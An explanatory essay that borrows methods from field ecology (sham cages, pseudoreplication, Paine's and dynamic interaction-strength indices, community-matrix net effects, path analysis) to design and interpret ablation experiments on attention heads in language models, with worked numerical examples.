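Field ecologists often remove a predator by fencing it out, but the fence itself can also affect the plot. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, gives the example of a study of foxes that compares fenced with unfenced fields. Hawks may use the fence posts as perches to hunt from, and ecologists could then mistake the hawks' effect for an effect of the foxes. The remedy is a procedural control, which repeats the procedure without the treatment. In a drug trial, for example, control mice receive an injection of salt water.

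The equivalent for a cage is a partial cage that predators can enter. Summerson and Peterson (1984), in *Role of predation in organizing benthic communities of a temperate-zone seagrass bed*, set up full mesh cages, cages with one wall missing and open plots on the coast of North Carolina. After two months, they counted mobile surface animals, such as crabs and scallops, in the seagrass. Open plots had an average of 1.3 per sample, partial cages 8.2 and full cages 13.2. The partial cages account for 6.9 of the 11.9 extra animals in the full cages, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Without the partial cages, the tenfold difference between open plots and full cages would have looked like the effect of keeping predators out.

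On bare sand nearby, the same cages gave a reliable result for animals living in the sediment. Partial cages held about as many animals as open plots, and full cages held about three times as many, so predators were responsible for the difference. A cage can therefore distort one measurement but not another, which is a reason to repeat the control in each new setting, though many ecologists do not. *Platypus predation has differential effects on aquatic invertebrates* (2020) reviewed experiments that fenced out predators on land and found only two that reported using sham fences. In *Impacts of Birds vs. Invertebrate Predators on Rocky Intertidal Community Structure*, Menge (2025) kept birds off the rocks with upturned wire letter baskets and relied on an earlier researcher's tests for side effects. One of those tests put cages on vertical rock that gulls could not reach, so any difference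 between caged and uncaged plots had to come from the cage.

Hurlbert remarks that an untreated control would be unnecessary if a system were certain to stay the same when left alone. A network with fixed weights meets that condition. The removal procedure can still have effects of its own, so researchers measure these by removing random components of the same kind.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), this control changed the conclusion. The goal was to stop a model that takes images and text from naming a misleading label in a picture instead of the object shown. Removing selected heads raised accuracy by about one point. On the easy and medium test sets, removing random heads from the same layers did equally well, to within five answers out of 3,166. Removing the selected heads did better only on the hard set, by 28 answers. Each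 set had only one random draw, so even that difference is uncertain, and the paper does not claim that its selection was better for this model.

Controls are more informative when they resemble the chosen components. *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention to a target, tested the top 32 by mean ablation and kept eight. It paired each of the eight with a control head of similar output size from the same layer. On 256 new prompts, removing the eight had a much larger effect than removing the controls.

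Huang removed heads one at a time from a model that was continuing a repeated sequence of four words, and picked the five with the largest effects. On held-out examples, removing one of these five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, and a drop of that size reduces the probability by about a third. For comparison, the average drop per head was 0.029 over 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 0.051 over 1,000 random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. No random set had an average drop as large as that of the chosen five. The chosen heads help with the task, but the same comparison works for heads that do harm.

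To test whether the five heads mattered specifically for copying, Huang also measured their effect on arithmetic. Their effect on copying was larger by an average of 0.139, but about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a larger rerun, the difference fell to 0.056, which 27% of random sets equalled or exceeded. The heads clearly matter for copying, but that may be because the model needs them for most tasks.

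A partial cage leaves the predator's access intact, but removing a random head takes away whatever that head was doing, so the two controls are not exactly equivalent. A closer equivalent to the partial cage would be to replace the chosen head's output with its output on a different prompt that needs the same answer. Later layers would still receive an output from another prompt, but it would contain the relevant information. If the score rose anyway, the substitution would be the likely cause.

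### Many prompts from one template

Hurlbert introduced the word pseudoreplication for statistical tests that treat measurements as independent when they are not, or that use repeated samples from one plot as if each were a separate plot. In one example, a researcher studies how maple leaves rot in a lake by putting eight bags of them at one spot where the water is 1 metre deep and eight at one spot where it is 10 metres deep. A significant difference is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is not evidence that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

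Researchers who study language models can easily make the same mistake, because a program can fill one sentence template with thousands of names. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 naming sentences came from 15 templates. That is ample for a conclusion about those templates, but for a conclusion about naming in general the sample is closer to 15. Survey statisticians use a formula for such cases:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

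where N is the number of prompts, n is the number per template and ρ is the share of the variation in the effect that comes from differences between templates. Suppose ρ is 0.2. Then 1,500 prompts from 15 templates are worth 72 independent ones, and 100,000 prompts from the same templates are worth only 75. With a single template, 500 prompts are worth five, and as ρ approaches 1 they are worth one.

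The remedy is to write more templates, average the effect within each, and calculate the uncertainty from the spread between those averages. Held-out data should also come from templates that the search did not use. Huang's held-out examples used new words in the same four-word pattern, so they confirm the result for that pattern but provide little evidence about copying in ordinary prose. Similarly, testing one model provides only one observation for a claim about language models in general, however many prompts are used.

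### The best of 1,000 components that do nothing

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 components whose removal has no effect on average, and measures each effect with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. That standard error is realistic, since if a removal changes the outcome on 100 of 2,000 questions at random, the net change has a standard deviation of 10 questions, or 0.5 points.

If 1,000 components do nothing, and the effect of removing each is measured independently with a standard error of 0.5 points, any one removal has about a 1 in 1,450 chance of appearing to help by 1.6 points (3.2 standard errors) or more. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 will do so is about 50%. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best removal will appear to help by about 1.6 points. About 20 others will appear to help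 by at least 1 point.

Real improvements are hard to find among so many chance ones. If removing one more component truly helped by 1 point, that component would rank first only about 12% of the time and in the top ten about 37% of the time. This is one reason to take a shortlist to the next stage rather than only the top-ranked component.

Measuring the top-ranked component again on held-out questions removes the bias introduced by selecting it. If removing the component has no real effect, the luck that ranked it first will not carry over to new questions, so the improvement measured on them will average zero. This works only if the held-out questions play no part in the choice. If a researcher tests several components on them and reports the best, the result is biased again.

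The winner of a search will always beat the average random component on the data used to pick it, so comparing them on that data is unfair. Huang avoided this by comparing both on held-out examples. Another fair test compares the winner's gain with the largest gain a search would find if no removal had a real effect. For each question, the researcher randomly decides whether to swap the intact and ablated results, makes the same swaps for every component, and records the largest apparent gain. Repeating this many times shows how large a gain the search produces by chance, even when the components' effects are correlated.

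A simpler method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 1,000 components, each component must pass at 0.005%, which requires an improvement of 3.9 standard errors, or 1.95 points. The useless winner, at 1.6 points, would usually fail, but a component that truly helped by 1 point would also fail about 97% of the time. Testing only a shortlist of ten on fresh data lowers the threshold to 1.3 points, so a shortlisted component that truly helps is more likely to pass. With only ten components to run, the researcher can also use four times as many questions, which halves the standard error and lowers the threshold to about 0.65 points. All these thresholds assume that the standard error is right. If the 2,000 questions came from a few templates, the estimated standard error would be too small, and useless components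 would pass.

### Whether the score still measures the behaviour

A score can pass all these checks without the behaviour of interest having improved. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a program reads the letter it gives. In 80 answers the model writes a sentence that the program cannot parse, and it gets 70% of the others right, for a score of 64.4%. If removing a head makes every answer a single letter, the score could rise to 70% with no change in what the model knows. The gain would recur on fresh questions, and removing random heads would not reproduce it. A large rise in accuracy, such as SmolLM3's 13 points on arithmetic, could therefore come from better calculation or from more answers in the form that the scorer accepts.

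A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If a program accepts any response that contains the right answer, a model can get full marks by listing every option, so a removal that made the model more long-winded would raise its score. A language model used as a grader may also reward confidence or length.

Several checks take little work. The researcher can count unreadable answers before and after the removal, or bypass the written answer and compare the logits of the answer options. A stricter grader can mark the same responses again without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Hurlbert lists such blind procedures as a remedy for experimenter bias. Reading a sample of the answers that changed from wrong to right often reveals a change of format immediately.

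Accuracy can also miss real effects. GPT-2 Small scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic problems, so no removal could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where a removal might greatly reduce its confidence without changing any answer. The log-probability of the right answer still varied on both tasks. But log-probability can rise without any answer changing, so a claim that a removal makes a model more accurate needs both measures.

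## Measuring interaction strength

After confirming that removing a component raises a score, a researcher may want to compare the strength of its effect with that of other components. The raw difference between the intact and ablated runs is a poor guide. A head may produce a large difference only because it adds a large vector to the residual stream. Ecologists have the same problem when they compare populations of different sizes. Clearing 1,000 snails from a shore may change it more than removing four starfish, even if a single starfish has a larger effect than a single snail.

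The starting level of the outcome matters too. Losing 30 barnacles is far more serious for a population of 50 than for one of 5,000. *Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* (1999) compared raw differences with three proportional measures, using simulated and published data. Raw differences emphasised effects on very abundant prey, while the proportional measures emphasised effects on extremely rare prey. The choice of measure strongly influenced which interactions looked most important and whether a community seemed to have a keystone species.

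### Three indices

Ecologists use "interaction strength" for many different quantities, including the coefficients of the community matrix, which describe direct effects. Three indices use the results of removal experiments. Paine proposed the simplest in 1992, for experiments that compare prey in plots with and without a predator:

Paine's index = (N₊ − N₋) / (P × N₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of prey at the end of the experiment in the plots with and without predators, and P is the number of predators, which the experimenter keeps constant. Dividing the difference by N₋ turns it into a proportion, and dividing by P gives the effect of one predator.

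The dynamic index uses the natural logarithm of the ratio and also divides by t, the time over which the effect developed:

Dynamic index = ln(N₊ / N₋) / (P × t)

Power and colleagues proposed community importance as part of their definition of a keystone species:

Community importance = ((T₊ − T₋) / T₊) / p

T is any measurable trait of the community, such as its number of species or the abundance of one species. T₊ is its value in the intact community and T₋ its value after the deletion. The variable p is the deleted species' abundance before the deletion, usually its biomass divided by that of all other species.

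Suppose that after one month a plot with 4 predators has 20 prey and a plot without predators has 50. Let the trait be the number of prey, t be 1 month, and p be 0.05.

| Index | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paine's index | (20 − 50) / (4 × 50) | −0.15 | Each predator lowers the number of prey by 15% of the predator-free number |
| Dynamic index | ln(20 / 50) / (4 × 1) | about −0.23 | Each predator multiplies the number of prey by about 0.8 per month |
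| Community importance | ((20 − 50) / 20) / 0.05 | −30 | The proportional change is 30 times the predators' share of biomass |

The results are negative because there are more prey after the removal. An interfering component would also have a negative value, because the model's score rises without it. The three numbers have different units, so −30 does not indicate a stronger effect than −0.15. For community importance, a value of 1 or −1 means that a species' effect is proportional to its abundance. A keystone species has a value much further from zero.

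Two of the indices treat increases and decreases unequally. Suppose a second species has the reverse of the predator's effect, so that there are 50 prey with it and 20 without it. Before dividing by abundance, Paine's formula gives −0.6 for the predator and +1.5 for the helpful species, while community importance gives −1.5 and +0.6. Only the logarithm gives equal and opposite values, −0.92 and +0.92. A researcher who used Paine's index to compare harmful and helpful species would therefore overrate the helpful ones.

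### What the indices assume

Novak and Wootton (2010), in *Using experimental indices to quantify the strength of species interactions*, tested Paine's index and the dynamic index on mathematical models of a predator and its prey. In one model, the prey reproduce, limit their own numbers by crowding, and lose some of their number to predators:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − aNP

Here dN/dt is the rate at which the number of prey changes, r is their growth rate when uncrowded, K is the largest number the habitat can support, and a is the attack rate, the fraction of the prey that one predator eats per unit of time. If both plots have reached equilibrium, dN/dt is zero, so the plot without predators has K prey and the plot with predators has K(1 − aP/r). Substituting these into Paine's index gives −a/r.

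K cancels out of the index, but r remains. If one prey species reproduces twice as fast as another, its index will be half as large even when predators eat both at the same rate. Comparing predation on different prey therefore also requires measuring how fast each prey population grows.

Paine's index also fails if new prey arrive from outside, as barnacle larvae do when they drift in from the sea. Suppose I prey arrive per unit of time and a fraction m die of other causes:

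dN/dt = I − mN − aNP

At equilibrium, Paine's index now gives −a/(m + aP), which depends on the number of predators. If the prey in the example had arrived this way, the index for the same predator would be −0.15 in a plot with four predators and −0.27 in a plot with one, even though it feeds the same way in both. Novak and Wootton show that dividing by N₊ instead of N₋ gives −a/m, which is −0.375 in both plots. No such simple correction works if the prey also limit their own numbers by crowding. Paine developed the index on a rocky shore, and marine biologists have been among its most frequent users, but many of the animals they study arrive from elsewhere as drifting larvae.

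The dynamic index does not require equilibrium. It comes from a model in which the number of prey after time t is the starting number multiplied by

e^((g − aP)t)

where g is the growth rate at the start. If both plots start with the same number of prey, they have the same g. Dividing one result by the other leaves e^(−aPt), and taking the logarithm and dividing by Pt leaves −a.

Plots in the field rarely start with equal numbers. Suppose the plot with predators started with 30 prey and the other with 40. Part of the final difference was then there from the beginning. Novak and Wootton recommend comparing growth instead:

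(ln(20/30) − ln(50/40)) / (4 × 1) = −0.16

The uncorrected value of −0.23 would have overstated the predator's effect by almost half. The correction works only if both plots start with numbers similar enough for crowding to affect them about equally.

The time between counts also has to be short. Once the plots have settled at 20 and 50 prey, the ratio stops changing but t keeps increasing, so after ten months the index would have shrunk to −0.023. In Novak and Wootton's simulations, the dynamic index was as accurate near equilibrium as far from it, provided that the plots started with equal numbers of prey and the counts were close together, although some ecologists had concluded that it works only far from equilibrium. The index also works when prey arrive from outside, if they arrive in bursts and the ecologist times the counts to match.

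Both indices measure the direct effect of one species on another only if no other species intervenes. If the predator also eats a second predator of the same prey, removing it has two opposing effects on the prey, and either index gives the net effect per predator. Power and colleagues, by contrast, meant community importance to include indirect effects, and they advise running experiments long enough for those effects to appear. They define it as the change in a trait for a small change in a species' abundance. Complete removal is a practical substitute for that small change, but it gives the same result only if the effect is roughly proportional to abundance.

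Even a correct measurement may apply only in the community where ecologists made it. Peacor and Werner (2004), in *How Dependent Are Species-Pair Interaction Strengths on Other Species*, used 17 published studies to estimate how much a predator's presence changes its prey's feeding. In many of these studies the predator could frighten the prey but not kill it, for example because the experimenters added only its scent to the water. Most of the estimates were reductions of 20 to 80%, with a median of 45%. *Richness and density jointly determine context dependence in bacterial interactions* reports that interactions between bacteria also generally weakened when one more strain was present.

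Neural networks automatically meet several of the indices' conditions. The intact and ablated models start with the same text, nothing arrives from outside, and the computation for each token finishes in a fixed number of steps. But an ablation still measures a net effect, which depends on which other components are present, as Nam and colleagues found.

### A few strong interactions and many weak ones

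Ecologists who measure many interactions in one community usually find that most are weak and a few are strong. Paine tested seven invertebrate grazers on rock covered almost entirely by young kelp. Power and colleagues report that after eight months, most of the grazers had per-animal effects close to zero and a few had strong effects. The simple community reduced noise and let Paine test each grazer separately, but the results may not carry over to a natural shore. Another experiment, in an old field, found a similar pattern in the effects of praying mantises on more than a dozen groups of insects and other arthropods. *Potter Cove's Heavyweights* estimated interaction strengths in an Antarctic food web without removing any species and also found a few strong links and many weak ones.

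Berlow, Neutel and colleagues (2004), in *Interaction strengths in food webs*, find this pattern striking because it recurs across measures that are all called interaction strength but otherwise have little in common. They also warn that it might arise by chance. Multiplying many independent random factors produces a skewed distribution even if each factor is symmetrical. If ten independent factors, such as how often two species meet, were each equally likely to double or halve an interaction's strength, about 5% of interactions would be at least 64 times as strong as the median, with no special biological cause.

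The index can also produce some of the skew. A nearly full predator eats a limited number of prey, and that number may be most of a rare species but only a small fraction of a common one. *Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* shows that in this case all three proportional measures are biased towards a few strong effects, mostly on the rarest prey.

The pattern has exceptions. Sala and Graham (2002), in *Community-wide distribution of predator–prey interaction strength in kelp forests*, studied 45 species that graze on microscopic young kelp in California. They put eight of these species in separate aquariums with kelp growing on microscope slides and counted the surviving kelp for three weeks. Tanks without grazers served as controls. They used the dynamic index, which suited the experiment because each species was alone with the kelp, all tanks started with about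 the same density of kelp, and no new kelp could arrive. They then predicted the strengths of the other 37 species from body size. The results fell into two groups of roughly equal size, with medians of 0.02% and 0.90% of the kelp removed per square metre per animal per day. Strong interactions were not rare in this community, although most of the evidence comes from predictions.

Results for language models resemble the usual ecological pattern. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the outputs of attention heads, one at a time, with their outputs on a different input. Most heads had little or no effect on the model's answer, but a handful in the middle layers had a large one. Replacing the outputs of these few heads together reproduced most of the change in behaviour, while replacing those of the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing.

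Huang's copying experiment in GPT-2 Small shows how uneven the effects can be. The average fall in log-probability was 0.412 for the five strongest heads and 0.029 for all 144, which gives totals of about 2.1 and 4.2. So 3.5% of the heads account for roughly half of the summed effect, in which harmful heads count as negative. The skew is unlikely to be noise, since the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on two separate halves of the data (correlation 0.974).

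This skew weakens the comparison with random components. If most heads do almost nothing, nearly any head with a real effect will have a larger one than a typical random head, whether or not it is among the most important.

### Strength per animal and total effect

Berlow and colleagues caution that a species with a weak effect on one measure may have a strong effect on another. The kelp grazers are an example. The figures below are for kelp removed per day.

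| Grazer | Removed by one animal per square metre | Animals per square metre | Removed by all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lithopoma undosum*, a large snail | 1.54% | 0.18 | 0.28% |
| *Tegula eiseni*, a smaller snail | 0.90% | 21.9 | 19.7% |

The large snail has the strongest effect per animal of all the species Sala and Graham list, but the small snail removes about 70 times as much kelp in total, which is more than two-thirds of the grazing by all the species together. These totals are approximate because the density figures come from different times and places, and the effect per animal for *Tegula* is predicted from its size.

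The column of totals shows which species is eating the most kelp now, while the effect per animal helps to predict what would happen if numbers changed. The white sea urchin *Lytechinus anamesus* is usually so scarce that it has almost no effect on young kelp, but local populations can reach 60 per square metre. At 0.57% per animal, they could remove 34% of the young kelp per day.

Novak and Wootton similarly recommend effects per animal for comparing pairs of species. To compare several predators of one prey at one place and time, they suggest multiplying each predator's effect per animal by its abundance, which reverses the index's division by abundance.

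### A proposal for scaling ablation effects

The same approach can be adapted to language models by treating the size of a component's output as its abundance. What follows is a proposal, not an established method:

per-unit effect = change in score on removal / component's share of output size

A component's output size here means the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), averaged over the test prompts. A head's share is its output size divided by the total for all heads. If the experimenter replaces the output with an average instead of zeros, the relevant size is the length of the difference between the output and that average, because the replacement removes only that difference.

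Suppose removing head A raises a test score by 2.0 points and removing head B raises it by 0.5. Head A has a share of 0.20 and head B a share of 0.01.

| | Gain on removal | Share of output | Gain per unit of share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 points | 0.20 | 10 |
| Head B | 0.5 points | 0.01 | 50 |

(With the ecologists' sign convention, the last column would be −10 and −50.) A researcher who can remove only one head and wants the highest score would do best to remove A. This is like comparing several predators of one prey at one place, where Novak and Wootton recommend the total effect. B ranks first per unit because it does five times as much harm as A for the amount it writes. B is a good candidate for closer study, since a head whose small output has a noticeable effect may have a specialised function. The researcher would have to measure on other tasks whether removing B has fewer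 side effects than removing A.

For the direct effect on a logit, the per-unit figure has a geometric meaning. A head with output c contributes

u · c = |u| |c| cos θ

to a token's logit, where |u| and |c| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. Dividing by |c| leaves |u| cos θ. The figure therefore depends on the direction of the head's output relative to the token's vector, whatever its size. For a net effect on a test score, this is only a loose guide, because later components also respond.

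*Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi, 2026) studies a model that detects prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Unlike this proposal, which divides by output size, the paper scores each head by multiplying its direct effect on the decision by its share of its layer's attention output and by the layer's share of the total. A larger output already produces a larger direct effect, so the multiplication counts size twice and favours heads that dominate the decision.

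Bouger and colleagues tested their combined score by removing the six top-ranked heads and measuring the fall in F1, a single measure of missed attacks and false alarms. Including output size helped when heads were chosen using correctly detected attacks, where F1 fell by 0.014 with the combined score, 0.009 with the direct effect alone and 0.007 with the share alone. It hurt when heads were chosen using correctly accepted harmless text, where the direct effect alone did best, with a fall of 0.015 against 0.009 for the combined score.

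Their measure of share would not work as a denominator. It depends on how much smaller a vector becomes after subtracting one part, and any part whose subtraction makes the vector larger gets a share of zero. A head that opposes the other heads could therefore have a large output but a share of zero, a problem that using vector length avoids.

### Why small denominators mislead

Novak and Wootton point out that when there are very few predators, dividing by their number produces very large estimates. Dividing by a small share also magnifies the error in a measured gain. If each gain in the example has a standard error of 0.5 points, head A's per-unit effect is 10 with a standard error of 2.5, and head B's is 50 with a standard error of 50, so B's lead could easily be due to chance. Removing a useless head with a share of 0.001 has about a 16% chance of showing a gain of at least 0.5 points,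 which means a per-unit effect of 500 or more. A ranking of many heads by this measure would therefore tend to put heads with tiny outputs at the top.

One safeguard is to also require a large total effect, as Power and colleagues do for keystone species. For a language model, the researcher could keep only the components whose raw effect holds up on fresh data, then rank those by effect per unit. Reporting the raw effect and the share beside the ratio would also let readers see when a high value comes mainly from a small share.

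Dividing by abundance also misleads when the effect is not proportional to it. Suppose two starfish keep a rock as clear of mussels as eight would. The effect per starfish is then four times as large on the rock with two as on the rock with eight, although the animals are the same. *Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* suggests that this may be common for keystone predators. A researcher can check a head for this problem by running the model with the head's output at half strength. If that produces about half the gain of full removal, a per-unit figure is a fair summary. If it produces nearly all of the gain or almost none, the figure depends on how much of the output the researcher removed.

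The result also depends on how abundance is measured. Switching off Ji and colleagues' "keystone neurons" removed the model's whole score. If abundance is their share of all neurons, their community importance is 1 / 0.000072, or about 14,000. If abundance is their share of total output size, and they produced 10% of it, their community importance would be 10.

Log-probability is a better scale for the numerator than accuracy, because a proportional change in accuracy is undefined if the intact model scores 0%. The difference in log-probability between the intact and ablated models equals ln(probability with the head / probability without it), which has the same form as the numerator of the dynamic index. This measure treats increases and decreases equally, and dividing it by the head's share would give a per-unit effect. It doesn't need to be divided by time, because both runs perform the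 same number of steps.

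## Separating direct effects from indirect effects

An ablation measures a component's net effect as a single number, but different mechanisms can produce the same number. One head may write directly to the answer's logit, while another acts only by changing what later heads do. A single head can also do both, with opposite effects. It may lower the answer's logit directly but change later heads in a way that makes the answer more likely overall. Ecologists know of similar cases, in which predators benefit animals they eat, and they use a short algebraic method to work out when this happens.

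### The community matrix

In a community whose populations have settled at steady numbers, adding a few animals of one species immediately changes the growth rates of the species it eats, feeds or crowds out. The community matrix, A, lists these immediate changes. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the growth rate of species i for each unit added to species j. Every other species is held at its current number, so each entry is a direct effect. The diagonal entries are each species' effect on its own growth, which is usually negative because of crowding.

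Ecologists have given this name to several different matrices. In *Characterizing species interactions to understand press perturbations*, Novak, Yeakel and colleagues (2016) blame this confusion for holding back the use of the theory. Berlow and colleagues distinguish the community matrix, which describes the growth of a whole population, from the interaction matrix, which describes growth per animal. If one extra starfish lowers the growth rate of a mussel population by 0.001 per mussel per day, the entry in the interaction matrix is −0.001 per day. In a bed of 10,000 mussels, the entry in the community matrix is −10 mussels per day.

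Let n be a list of small departures from the steady numbers, and let b be a list of constant outside pushes on growth, such as an ecologist releasing animals at a fixed rate. Near equilibrium,

dn/dt = An + b

Once the community has settled again, dn/dt is zero, so An = −b. Solving for n gives

n = −A⁻¹b

where A⁻¹, the inverse of A, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by A. Column j of −A⁻¹ gives the final change in every species for a constant push of one unit on species j. As Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, explain, A contains only direct interactions, but a sustained push on one species reaches the others through the whole network. The entries of −A⁻¹ are therefore net effects.

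For example, a predator might feed on two competing prey species. It rarely eats prey 2 but eats a lot of prey 3, the stronger competitor.

| | Effect of the predator | Effect of prey 2 | Effect of prey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On the predator** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **On prey 2** | −0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| **On prey 3** | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |

A constant push of one unit on the predator works through the community as follows:

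1. The predator rises by 1, at which point its own crowding balances the push.
2. Prey 3 falls by 0.9.
3. Prey 2 loses 0.2 to the predator and gains 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the decline of its competitor.

The net effect of the predator on prey 2 is

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.52

The predator eats prey 2 and reduces its numbers at first, but eventually increases them, once prey 3 has had time to decline. Similarly, *Pisaster* eats chitons, but the chitons in Paine's experiment left the plot after *Pisaster* was removed.

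The calculation multiplies effects along each path and then adds up the paths. Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas (2025), in *Measures of net effects in signed social and ecological networks*, define net effects this way for any network of positive and negative links. If every species limits itself by 1, as here, and B is the matrix of effects between different species, then

−A⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

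where I is the identity matrix, B contains the direct effects, B² contains the effects along all paths of two steps, and so on. The sum makes sense only if the entries of B have no units. Ecologists arrange this by dividing each effect on a species by that species' limit on itself. The limits matter a great deal. If prey 3 limited itself by only 0.5, it would fall by 1.8 instead of 0.9, and the net effect on prey 2 would be +1.24.

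Real predators also gain from eating, which creates loops. Suppose each unit of prey 3 raises the predator's growth rate by 0.5. Going once around the loop from predator to prey 3 and back multiplies an effect by −0.45, and the effect can go around any number of times. The predator therefore rises by only 1 − 0.45 + 0.45² − … = 1/1.45, or about 0.69, and prey 2 gains 0.36. If the ecologist instead held the predator exactly one unit above its old level, prey 2 would gain the full 0.52. An ablation resembles this second experiment, because it sets a component's output to a chosen value whatever the other components do.

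The sum over paths has no finite total when loops are strong. Gómez-Ambrosi and Calleja-Solanas show that it converges only if the spectral radius of B (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1. If the loop in the example multiplied effects by −1.2, the terms would be 1, −1.2, 1.44 and so on, growing in size without limit. The inverse would still correctly give the predator's rise as 1/2.2, or about 0.45, but nobody could interpret that number as a sum of direct and indirect effects.

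The community matrix is a limited guide to removals because it describes small changes near one equilibrium. Berlow and colleagues warn that a large entry need not predict a large effect when a species disappears. In *Interaction Matrices as Unifying Tools for Navigating Ecological Complexity*, Terry, Tabi and colleagues add that using one number for each pair of species assumes the effect is linear, when most real effects depend on how many animals are present. A third species can also change how two others interact. Ecologists still use such matrices widely, and Terry and colleagues counted them in 35 of the 210 articles that *Ecology Letters* published in 2023.

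### Predators that benefit their prey

*Press perturbations and indirect effects in real food webs* (Montoya, Woodward and colleagues, 2009) calculated the inverse matrix for nine unusually well-measured food webs to find out how often indirect effects reverse direct ones. One web came from an estuary in Scotland, one from an acid stream in England and seven from soils. For the stream, ecologists had dissected the guts of more than 4,000 predators and identified the prey inside. For the estuary's 86 species, the team estimated the strength of each feeding link from the ratio of predator to prey body mass.

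Montoya and colleagues then compared the signs of direct and net effects. A predator's direct effect on its prey is always negative, so a positive entry in −A⁻¹ means that indirect effects outweigh it. This happened in about 40% of predator–prey links, ranging from 22% in one soil web to 46% in another. A predator can help its prey by also eating another predator of that prey.

Weak direct effects were easier to reverse. In seven of the nine webs, the links where the predator had a positive net effect on its prey had weaker direct effects on average than the other links. In seven webs, species with few feeding links also had larger net effects on the rest of the web than species with many. Montoya and colleagues suggest that effects along the many paths from a well-connected species tend to cancel out. They found no clear relationship between a species' number of links and the average strength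 of its direct effects, so weak direct effects don't seem to explain why well-connected species had smaller net effects.

The 40% figure was calculated from estimated matrices, not by counting prey that declined when someone removed a predator, and errors in the estimates carry through to the inverse. The matrices also leave out competition between species for space, which was decisive in Paine's experiment, and the team had to assume how strongly each species limits itself. The team notes that Menge's 1995 study of 23 rocky-shore communities also put the contribution of indirect effects at 40%. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Menge measured the share of changes in community structure that indirect effects explained, while the team calculated the share of links whose sign they reversed. However, counting only reversals understates the importance of indirect effects, since many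 of them strengthen the direct effect.

### Birds, barnacles and snails

Field experiments can measure the separate paths as well as the total effect. The best-known attempt began when a colleague of Wootton's wondered whether birds affect *Nucella*, a predatory snail, as Wootton explains in an interview (Sridhar 2020, *Revisiting Wootton 1994*). Wootton used cages to keep birds off patches of rock on Tatoosh Island. If birds were eating many of the snails, the snails should have become more common inside the cages, but they declined.

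*Predicting Direct and Indirect Effects* (Wootton, 1994) reports that when cages kept birds out, one species increased and three kinds of animal decreased. Comparing caged and open plots could not explain why. At the time, ecologists usually explained such results by thinking up a plausible chain of interactions afterwards. Wootton wanted a more objective method and borrowed path analysis, which Sewall Wright had invented for population genetics.

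Path analysis starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The researcher uses regression to estimate each arrow's strength from how abundances vary together across plots. Multiplying the strengths along a path gives an indirect effect, as with the community matrix. Columbia Public Health's *Path Analysis* describes how the method divides a correlation into direct effects, indirect effects and a spurious part due to a shared cause. For example, two species may be common in the same plots only because both do well in heavy surf. The researcher cannot work out the whole diagram from the data, so has to propose the arrows first and compare alternatives.

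The resulting account of the bird experiment was as follows.

| Species | Change without birds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Pollicipes polymerus*, a goose-necked barnacle | Increased | Birds eat it |
| *Mytilus californianus*, a mussel | Decreased | Goose-necked barnacles took its space |
| *Semibalanus cariosus*, an acorn barnacle | Decreased | Goose-necked barnacles took its space, although there were fewer mussels to compete with |
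| *Nucella*, predatory snails | Decreased | They had fewer acorn barnacles to eat, although there were more goose-necked barnacles |

According to this account, birds directly affect only the goose-necked barnacle, and the other changes follow from its increase. The snails eat both barnacles, so the increase in one should have helped them and the decrease in the other should have harmed them. Their decline implies that the harmful effect was stronger.

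An explanation's fit to the data used to build it is weak evidence that it is right, so Wootton tested the path analysis's predictions with new experiments. These manipulated the snails, both barnacles and the birds independently. They tested 11 of the predicted interactions, and the results supported all 11.

In the interview with Sridhar, Wootton cautions that path analysis of a single set of abundances has trouble with effects that run both ways. Predators reduce the number of prey, but abundant prey also support more predators, and both effects can't be estimated from one correlation. He adds that the estimated strength of an effect depends on how much the species happened to vary. Bird numbers vary little naturally, so without the cages the analysis would probably have missed the birds' influence.

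Language models don't have the problem of effects that run both ways, because within the computation of one token, later components can't affect earlier ones. The problem of variation remains, because under mean ablation, a component that does nearly the same thing on every test prompt will seem unimportant even if the model depends on it.

### The same arithmetic in a network

Suppose an early head directly adds −0.2 to an answer's logit and also weakens a later head that lowers the same logit. The later head outputs 0.1 units when the early head is present and 1.0 units when it is removed. Each unit lowers the answer's logit by 0.8, and all other components together add 2.0 to it.

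| | Intact model | Early head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Other components | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Early head | −0.20 | 0 |
| Later head | −0.08 | −0.80 |
| **Answer's logit** | **1.72** | **1.20** |

Removing the early head lowers the answer's logit by 0.52, even though the head's direct effect is to reduce that logit, because the later head then suppresses the answer at full strength. The numbers match those in the predator example, with the early head as the predator, the later head as prey 3 and the logit as prey 2. A researcher who deleted every head with a negative direct effect, hoping to make the right answer more likely, would make this model worse.

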